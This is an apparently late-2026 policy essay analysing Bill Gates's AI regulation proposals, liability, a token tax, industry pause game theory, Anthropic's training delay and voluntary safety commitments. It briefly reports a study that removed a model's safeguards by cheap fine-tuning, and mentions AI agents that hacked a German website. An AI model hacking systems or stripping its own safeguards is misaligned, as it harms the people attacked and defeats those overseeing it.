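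Opponents would first ask how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). By that standard, the laboratory trial weakens Gates's case, because novices with AI did no better overall than novices with the internet. Open weights also have benefits that closed models can't fully match. Outside researchers can study them in detail, and a hospital can run them without sending patient records to another company. They are often cheaper too, which should matter to Gates, whose foundation is trying to get AI into African clinics.

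The most practical objection is that Congress can't stop a release in China, and Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. An American criminal could download one of those instead. The law might then do more to weaken American open-weight developers than to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

The case for the rule is still the stronger one for the most capable models. If an evaluation showed that a model gave a trained biologist serious help in making a pathogen, cheaper clinic software would not justify letting everyone have it. For much weaker models, the case against is stronger, because the rule would give up real benefits to prevent little harm. The rule therefore depends almost entirely on how "sufficiently powerful" is defined. Congress would do better to define it by what a model can do in evaluations than by its size or the computing power behind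 it, since developers keep getting more ability out of the same resources. A US ban alone would mostly give defenders time until a comparable model appeared in China or elsewhere, but they could use that time to fix some of the thousands of known software flaws that remain.

The rule might also apply to some closed models. Many companies let customers adjust a model through an online service. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), used this method to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A company can at least monitor such a service and shut it down. A sensible law would distinguish between safeguards that customers can weaken under supervision and those that anyone can remove permanently.

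### Steps six and seven: children and defence

Gates's sixth step is a set of federal standards for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The standards would require reliable age checks and prohibit designs meant to replace human relationships for minors. The News International reported that he prefers this to piecemeal lawsuits. In the August essay, he noted that China generally restricts companion apps, bans designs that foster emotional dependence, and forbids minors to have virtual relatives or romantic partners. The main drawback of his proposal is that adults would also have to prove their age, by handing over identity documents or face scans.

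The seventh step is to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Gates wants incentives to replace vulnerable human-written code with more secure AI-written code, and a global early-warning system that uses AI to spot attacks. He treats biological threats as the more frightening of the two. Tech Brew reported that he puts the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, although its summary gives no calculation.

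Rewriting old code is a good idea in principle because it addresses the source of the backlog of unrepaired flaws. But banks and power companies keep old software partly because it works and nobody fully understands it, so a rushed replacement could cause the kind of outage Gates wants to prevent.

### An international body

The letter is about the United States, apart from a call for international cooperation, including with China, on cyber and biological risks. In August Gates went further and proposed a new global organisation. His reason, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*, is that even countries with their own AI institutions "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders". According to GeekWire, he would model it on nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties.

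He didn't explain what he would take from each, but they solve different problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI equivalent would need something physical to inspect, most likely the data centres and advanced chips that companies use to train frontier models. Monitoring chips would be harder than monitoring uranium, because the same chips can train a drug-discovery model or one that finds security flaws.

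The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards but mostly leaves inspection of airlines to national authorities. Countries have to say where their own rules differ. The common standards look like the easiest part to copy for AI, starting with shared definitions of a serious incident and common methods for safety evaluations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with those that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Restrictions on chip sales could play a similar role for AI, though the ozone negotiators had an advantage because chemical companies were already developing replacements for a fairly small group of products.

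Gates expects the framework to take years to build, but he also thinks AI has already crossed the biological threshold. In the meantime, he suggests that governments that host leading AI companies or control essential supplies start meeting now, before competition makes cooperation harder. Few countries fit that description, so they could begin without waiting for the rest of the world.

### Why not leave it to the companies or the courts?

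Gates gives two reasons for rejecting self-regulation. First, he told the *Times*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that companies were responding to the market, and that what the market rewards may conflict with what is best for society. A company that delays a model for more testing bears the cost of the delay and loses customers to its competitors, so even executives who want to be careful might welcome a law that makes everyone wait. Second, he wrote in the August essay that he welcomed the companies' proposals, but that deciding these questions is not their role in a democracy.

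He used stronger language when the *Times* asked about the voluntary measures that the White House and industry leaders were developing. He was dumbfounded by them. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" In September he repeated the argument on NBC and, as Reuters reported, called on Congress to legislate. Free Press Journal's *'AI Powerful Enough To Enable A Billion Deaths'* added that he wanted lawmakers and law enforcement to work with developers on safeguards.

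Lawsuits are a more interesting alternative because the fear of being sued might make companies careful without new rules. Gates ridiculed the idea in his conversation with Ezra Klein that month, using his example of 100 million deaths, but the numbers support his objection.

The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented by a safety rule at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. At that rate, the damage from 100 million deaths would be $1,370 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual economic output. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The damage would be about 780 times that. If the victims' families took over the entire company at that price, they would get $17,500 for each death.

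The department's figure is meant for small reductions in risk, so applying it to a catastrophe on this scale is crude, and courts often award less for a wrongful death. But even at $1 million per death, the total would be $100 trillion, 57 times what Anthropic was worth. The families would get far less than the company's market value, because its shares would collapse as soon as investors learned what had happened.

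The effect on the company's decisions before a disaster matters more than the unpaid compensation afterwards. At $13.7 million each, about 128,000 deaths would use up all $1.75 trillion, and further deaths would cost the shareholders nothing more. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the 100 million deaths, and a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm to society is $137 billion, far more than the precaution costs. But the shareholders' expected loss is only $175 million, because they can't lose more than the company. If they think only about money, they will skip the precaution.

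Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's article *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly cover losses they would never have to pay. He found that the problem is milder if courts hold a company liable only when it has been careless, because reasonable care then frees it from liability. This doesn't help in the example above, because the company would still be spending $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $175 million.

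Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with regulation more generally. Lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and they cost nothing to run until somebody gets hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Frontier AI developers clearly know more about their models than the government does, but they couldn't pay for the worst cases. They might well escape a suit too, since the victims of an engineered pandemic would struggle to prove which model the terrorist had used or whether the attack would have failed without it. Shavell favoured using both tools together, which seems right for AI too. Lawsuits remain useful for fraud, faulty advice and other harms that a trillion-dollar company can easily pay for.

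Gabriel Weil, who offers the strongest defence of liability, accepts the problem and tries to work around it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents if the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, so that a company would pay for the large risk while it still had the money. He also suggested compulsory insurance. This is a serious answer to Gates, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that smaller accidents do occur. But it only works if smaller accidents come before a catastrophe, and a terrorist's first successful use of a model might be the catastrophe. Judges and juries would also have to be able to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen.

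Companies also have reasons other than fear of lawsuits to be careful. Executives don't want to kill 100 million people, and they and their families could be among the victims. That makes deliberate recklessness unlikely, but it does less to keep executives from being tempted to believe a risk is small when taking it seriously would mean spending a billion dollars and six months.

### The token tax

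Gates proposes that governments tax robots and tokens, the small units of text or data that AI models process. He wants the taxes to make automation slightly less attractive and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. His main argument, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot "right away as a business expense". He concludes that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

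Half of this argument holds up. Take a company that can either hire someone on $60,000 a year or buy $60,000 of AI services to do the same work. The employer's share of the main federal payroll taxes is 7.65%, or $4,590, and the AI services carry no such tax. But the company can deduct the wages, the payroll tax and the AI bill alike from its taxable profits. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the sums look like this:

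| | Worker | AI services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary or price | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer payroll tax | $4,590 | $0 |
| Cost before deductions | $64,590 | $60,000 |
| Corporate tax saved | $13,564 | $12,600 |
| Final cost | $51,026 | $47,400 |

The worker costs $3,626 more, entirely because of payroll tax. The write-off makes no difference. A robot is slightly different, because businesses traditionally had to spread the deduction for equipment over several years. Current US law generally lets them deduct the full price in the first year, much as they deduct wages. The tax treatment gives the robot a real advantage mainly when the company borrows to buy it and deducts the interest too.

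Gates's conclusion is sounder than his example. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo examined the whole tax system, including workers' taxes on their earnings. They estimated that the effective tax rate was roughly 25% or more on labour and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5% on equipment and software. In their model, this gap led companies to automate some work where the machine was barely better than the person, and moving to the best mix of taxes would have raised employment by about 4%.

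Their first choice, however, was to tax labour less and capital more. A special tax on automation was useful mainly if Congress couldn't do that. Cutting payroll tax on low and middle earners would reduce the bias Gates complains about, without anyone having to count tokens. But it would also reduce government revenue, which he wants to increase.

A token tax falls on something businesses use to produce other things, and economists have a general reason to dislike such taxes. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax people's income or spending rather than the inputs to production, so that there is more output to share. Gates replied in the August essay that this objection ignores the broader value of work to individuals and society. He thinks a country that AI has made much richer can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people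 employed.

More recent research gives him limited support. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, found that a robot tax makes sense while the workforce still includes people in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to switch. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, also found a case for taxing robots to protect workers who lose out, but it calculated a tax of only a few per cent, which might need to fall as automation spreads. These studies dealt mostly with industrial robots, which replace a narrower range of work than Gates expects AI to do. If he is right that there will be few new jobs to move into, the case for a lasting robot tax is stronger, but so is the case for taxing profits instead and sharing out the proceeds.

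A modest tax also wouldn't save many jobs. In the August essay, Gates described a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With payroll tax, the worker costs the employer $21.53 an hour. Charging the same 7.65% on the robot would raise its cost to $10.77, so the employer would still choose it. The robot tax would have to be about 115% to make the two costs equal. Gates promises only to slow the rush "a little", so he may accept this. The tax is then mostly a way to raise money, and Congress should compare it with other ways of doing so.

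There are also practical problems. A token is a poor measure of work, because one model may use a hundred times as many as another for the same task. The price of a token also tends to fall quickly, so a fixed charge per token could start out trivial and become heavy relative to the price. Charging a percentage of the AI bill would be simpler, but companies that run open-weight models on their own machines have no such bill. Gates wants to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper, but these uses can also replace workers, since a hospital often makes medicine cheaper by employing fewer clerks.

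Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the proposal within days. His company would have a lot to lose from it. In the December letter, Gates asked more broadly for tax rules that favour employment, which could include a token tax, a payroll tax cut or both.

### Human Reserved

Gates's most unusual idea is to keep some work for people even where machines could do it. He calls this Human Reserved and traces it to the carers of his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They understood what his father needed when he could no longer explain it. Gates thinks no robot could or should have done that job.

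His second reason for keeping some jobs off-limits to AI is that some workers can't realistically change careers. He doubts that a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction would find fulfilment working in an elder care facility. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reported that he therefore imagines two forms of protection, one permanent and the other temporary, for people late in their careers. AI might enter some occupations gradually over years or decades. In education and health care, he would let professionals use AI while keeping a person in charge. The December letter names teaching as one of the jobs he would reserve, and Tech Brew's list also includes athletes and childcare workers.

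The temporary form resembles what Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend for taxes. Both would protect people who planned their lives around an occupation without preserving the occupation for ever. But temporary protections tend to become permanent, because the people who benefit from them vote and organise. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, officially for safety, and attendants there still fill people's cars.

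In the August essay, Gates listed several questions he couldn't answer, including who decides which jobs to reserve, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another doesn't. The trade question probably matters most. A country can reserve teaching or nursing because the work happens where the pupil or patient is, but it can't easily reserve factory work, since customers will buy cheaper goods from a country that uses robots. Yet older manufacturing workers are one of the examples he gave Axios. Protecting them would also take tariffs, which he has not proposed.

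Customers and patients would pay for this too. A family that can't afford a human carer might prefer a good robot to nobody. The idea is harder to defend as a general employment policy than for jobs where human contact is a large part of what people want, and the market may protect many of those jobs anyway.

### Does he ask for too little?

Two days before the letter, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. Fried reported that Senator Bernie Sanders urged the country that same week to treat AI as a national emergency. Weingarten's demand implies a criticism of Gates, though she was not responding to him. Osmonbekov quoted him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", and Gates also says it can already help a terrorist kill on an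 enormous scale. If that is true, it seems strange to let the companies keep building more powerful models as long as they send in their test results.

Gates wrote in the letter that managing AI "would be a lot easier" if it were advancing more slowly. In August he said he would probably back a credible plan to slow AI down globally but didn't expect one because, as GeekWire summarised it, the geopolitical and economic forces are too strong. A pause by the United States alone would stop its own companies while Chinese ones caught up, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

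This is a reasonable argument against a national pause that starts tomorrow and has no end date, but a weaker one against asking for a global pause. Whether governments will agree to slow down depends partly on whether influential people ask them to, and Gates is trying to use his influence on causes that look harder, such as a new world organisation. A credible slowdown would need the same inspections that he wants that organisation to carry out. Once governments could check who was training which models, they could agree on limits with some confidence that others were keeping to them.

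Congress could also take a middle course between his position and Weingarten's. It could let companies continue for now but require them to stop training if an evaluation result exceeded a stated threshold, and let them resume only after showing that their safeguards worked. That would answer his complaint that the industry ignored its own milestones. As Fried and Stan describe the seven steps, the controls apply when a company releases a model, and none would stop the company from training a more dangerous one.

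## What can chief executives change without a law?

A chief executive can postpone a training run immediately, without waiting for the new Congress, which can't pass any of Gates's seven steps before January. On 30 November Dario Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become.

Chief executives can change quite a lot at their own companies, but slowing the whole industry is much harder. A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals can promise one another. Gates could help most where rivals want to be careful but don't trust each other to do the same. No source shows that he has done this, or that he influenced either company's proposals.

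### Are executives worried in private and silent in public?

Gates told the *New York Times* in August that people who understood AI were "very worried" in private, but that few tech executives would admit it. According to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, he described them telling each other "Hey, man, don't say that", because such talk could hurt "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He named many of the industry's leaders to Axios and said, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned."

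Outsiders can't check those conversations, but the public record suggests Gates is right that most of the leaders are worried. It gives less support to his claim that they stay silent about it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gates signed it too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the underlying risk of catastrophe was pretty high, although he was optimistic that people would rise to meet it.

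Executives became more outspoken soon after Gates's interview. In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026) reported that he also supported outside evaluators. In November he said of alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt" (quoted in Constantin, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*, 2026). Altman, in his reply to Amodei, endorsed independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

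Two chief executives fit Gates's description less well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a 2025 letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, but most of the letter was about the benefits. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sells chips to nearly every company in the AI race, said the same year that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang may have private doubts, but he has shown little sign of them in public.

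The explanation about money looks even weaker. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and the company still raised money when it went public in November and investors eagerly bought its shares. Perhaps they would have paid even more for a company with a more cheerful leader, or perhaps they took his warnings as evidence of a powerful product.

Gates may be closer to the truth about executives' silence on specific failures. An executive can warn about superintelligence in general without admitting that anything is wrong with the company's own products. Disclosing a specific failure is harder because it requires that admission, which may be why OpenAI officials reportedly kept quiet for weeks about the agents that had hacked a German website. If Gates can reach chief executives better than other campaigners, as he reportedly said, he would do better to ask them to disclose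 specific failures than to make another statement of concern.

### What one company can do

The head of an AI developer can make several useful decisions without waiting for Congress or a competitor, though usually with the board's support:

- **Delay training.** Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November to January.
- **Hold back a release.** Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
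- **Limit use inside the company.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.
- **Admit outside testers.** Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.
- **Pay for safety work.** A developer can move researchers and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.
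- **Support a law.** Amodei has published principles for one, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing.

Outside evaluators are probably the most valuable thing someone in Gates's position could ask for. They cost a company less than a long delay, and they can check whether it is keeping its other promises.

Microsoft made this kind of decision in January 2002, when Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through the company's server software. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers searched the code for flaws. The risk of losing customers had helped lead to the decision. The research firm Gartner had advised businesses hit by both worms to consider other web servers.

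The head of a bank, hospital or retailer could put similar pressure on AI developers by setting conditions for buying their models. A contract could require an independent audit, prompt notice of serious incidents and the right to suspend the service. The payment card industry has used contracts this way since 2004, when Visa, Mastercard and other card companies agreed on a common security standard. Shops that accept cards are required by contract to meet it.

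But card companies care about security because fraud costs them money, just as the worms cost Microsoft's customers money. A bank that buys an AI model to answer customers' questions will worry about leaked data and wrong answers, but it has little commercial reason to reject a cheaper model that might help a stranger make a pathogen. Purchasing conditions are therefore more promising against cyber risks than biological ones.

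Large cloud companies have more influence over AI developers than ordinary customers do, because they also sell those developers' models. Nadella could require outside evaluations for every frontier model that Microsoft offers, which would affect several developers at once. Gates still gives Microsoft some advice, so Nadella is probably the chief executive he can reach most easily, but no source reports that Gates has asked him to require these evaluations.

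Business customers can also lobby. When OpenAI asks for mandatory audits, critics can reply that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. They would find it harder to say this about a hospital chain or an electricity company.

### When can persuasion work?

Suppose two companies each choose whether to delay a dangerous model or race ahead with it. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

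| Illustration: racing always pays | B delays | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B delays, company A gets 3 points by delaying and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by 1 point either way, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if Gates assured each executive that the other would delay, both would still race.

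A penalty would change the result. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, a lone racer would get 2 and two racers would each get 0. Delaying would then be better by 1 point whatever the rival did. With these numbers, any penalty for racing or reward for delaying would be enough if it were above 1 point.

Anthropic has tried to create such a reward without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff, which encourages competitors to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

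This is plausible, since the same researchers can choose between several very rich employers. But the evidence comes from Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might mention the practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set its example, which encourages others to race as well. The reward seems large enough to spread practices that are fairly easy to adopt, but probably not large enough to make a company give up a year's lead.

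Rivals can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma because they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose A knows that if it races once, B will race in every later round. If A races, it gets 4 now and 2 in each later round. If it delays, it gets 3 every time. With these numbers, delaying is better if each round has a more than 50% chance of being followed by another. This only works if B can tell that A has raced. It also fails if A expects one big lead to settle the contest, as some executives fear could happen once AI can build its own successors.

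Persuasion has a better chance if both executives would rather delay together than race past a careful rival. In the next illustration, delaying together is worth 4 and racing past a careful rival is worth only 3. An executive might have this preference because a rushed model could cause a disaster that hurts the winner too.

| Illustration: each will delay if the other does | B delays | B races |
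| --- | --- | --- |
| **A delays** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is an assurance game, so each company's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to delay. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will delay, delaying is worth 2.2 to A on average (40% of 4 plus 60% of 1) and racing is worth 2.4. If A thinks the chance is 60%, delaying is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. Delaying is the better choice when A thinks the chance is above 50%. A go-between whom both executives trusted could therefore get them to delay without changing what either wants.

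Gates could in principle first convince executives that a disaster is likely enough to make winning alone unattractive, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. He could then reassure each executive that the other would cooperate. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded a competitor, so a go-between may have some distrust to overcome. It is less clear whether OpenAI's competitors would trust Gates, a founder of Microsoft, which is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

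The job also gets harder with more companies. If A needs four rivals to delay and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will delay is only about 41%. Some rivals are in China, where Gates would also have to reassure the government.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models without waiting for a promise from OpenAI. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had decided to meet a higher standard of alignment and security before training the new models. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails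 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) reported that the group's model estimated the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

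The two views are compatible. Anthropic has postponed one stage of training for one model, but its researchers are still looking for better methods, and the company can use whatever they find when the training run starts in January. So 42 days without pretraining may hurt the company somewhat in the market and still do very little to postpone the danger.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first. For that wait, the group estimated delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar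 work, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these numbers are very uncertain, but the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable.

The length of the delay is also an incomplete way to judge the decision. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, the benefit could be large even though the model was barely delayed. The public can't yet tell whether Anthropic did this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could answer this. Anthropic's stock-market listing also helps a little, since investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important.

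Amodei's legislative proposals go much further than his voluntary steps. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to the text Lifland quoted, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

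These powers would fill the largest gap in Gates's seven steps. Gates has said he agrees with the essay, so he may support more than he has asked Congress for.

Lifland's group still thinks Amodei asks for too little. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. It expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Both illustrations may apply here. A company could risk a six-week delay alone or in the hope that others will follow, but a delay of several years looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, which no chief executive could solve without governments.

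### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind their rivals. They said OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

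They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. A company would have little reason to trust its rivals' promises if nobody checked them, and it might break its own if there were no penalty.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually use its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that doing so gave competitors a clearer picture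 of OpenAI's position.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but had three objections to using it as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.
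- Companies could easily game it.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection should worry Gates in particular, because he warned in October that reinforcement learning is dangerous. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall. The plausible range is 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and a cap would give companies a strong reason to speed up everything it didn't cover. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures,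 but it would make a poor limit by itself.

The exchange of figures is more encouraging than the yardstick. OpenAI disclosed commercially sensitive figures, and Anthropic did the same less than two weeks later. Each company took a small risk that the other could see, which is a sensible way to build trust in an assurance game. Nothing suggests that they needed a go-between. Public pressure may have helped, since Mowshowitz quoted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

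As far as anyone has reported, Gates's part in this was to endorse both essays four days later, in the letter that Fried described. The consultations that Olson reported may have influenced Gates more than they influenced Amodei, who had been working on AI risks since 2016 and had published his first call for a slowdown a month before the Axios report.

### What the law lets executives do

In the United States, executives' duty to shareholders usually doesn't force them to race, though they sometimes imply that it does. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. A board could easily defend a six-week delay by arguing that a stolen model or a disaster would cost shareholders far more.

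The law limits how far chief executives can put other aims ahead of shareholder value. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because its controlling owners had openly justified it by saying they did not want to maximise the company's value for shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than an ordinary company because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

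The law can even push directors towards safety. After an outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors for having no system to keep the board informed about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019. Shareholders of an AI developer could make a similar argument against a board that ignored safety evaluations.

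Markets probably constrain executives more than courts do. Investors can sell their shares, and most boards can replace a chief executive whose caution costs too much. Zuckerberg is an exception because he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so if Gates persuaded him, the other shareholders could not overrule him.

Competition law is a more serious obstacle to joint action. The Sherman Act bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back new products could well count as one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding by its members because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence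 in 1978 and said that arguments against competition itself belonged in Congress.

A company can still decide on its own to delay a model and announce that decision. Rivals can usually develop common safety tests and share information about threats, as long as they don't also agree on prices or release dates. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date would be much legally riskier. This may be why Pachocki, in Kaplan's summary of the proposal, suggested that each company adopt the common limits individually.

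A go-between could also break antitrust law. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy among publishers to raise e-book prices, although Apple was not a publisher. If Gates told Altman that Amodei would delay a model provided OpenAI did the same, and then took Altman's answer back to Amodei, a court might find that Gates had organised an agreement between competitors. He would be safer persuading each executive separately, or asking the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance.

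Rivals have much more freedom to lobby together. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that competitors may campaign jointly for a law, even one that would hurt other companies. Altman and Amodei could therefore join Gates in asking Congress for a bill that includes a penalty for any company that trains a model without adequate safeguards.

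## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have only partly kept their voluntary safety promises. The leading developers have mostly kept promises that take little effort or help sell their products, such as publishing what their models can do. Their record is worse on promises that would slow them down or make them reveal secrets, and by June 2026 four of them had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

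Gates should take the companies' record of keeping promises seriously, because an executive who gives in to private pressure will usually offer a promise. Gates has publicly rejected self-regulation, but some promises have proved much more reliable than others.

### What companies have promised since 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, to let outsiders test them, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their models' weights from theft. The main flaw in the design, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,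 2025), was that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed them around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to hold a company to the promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them later.

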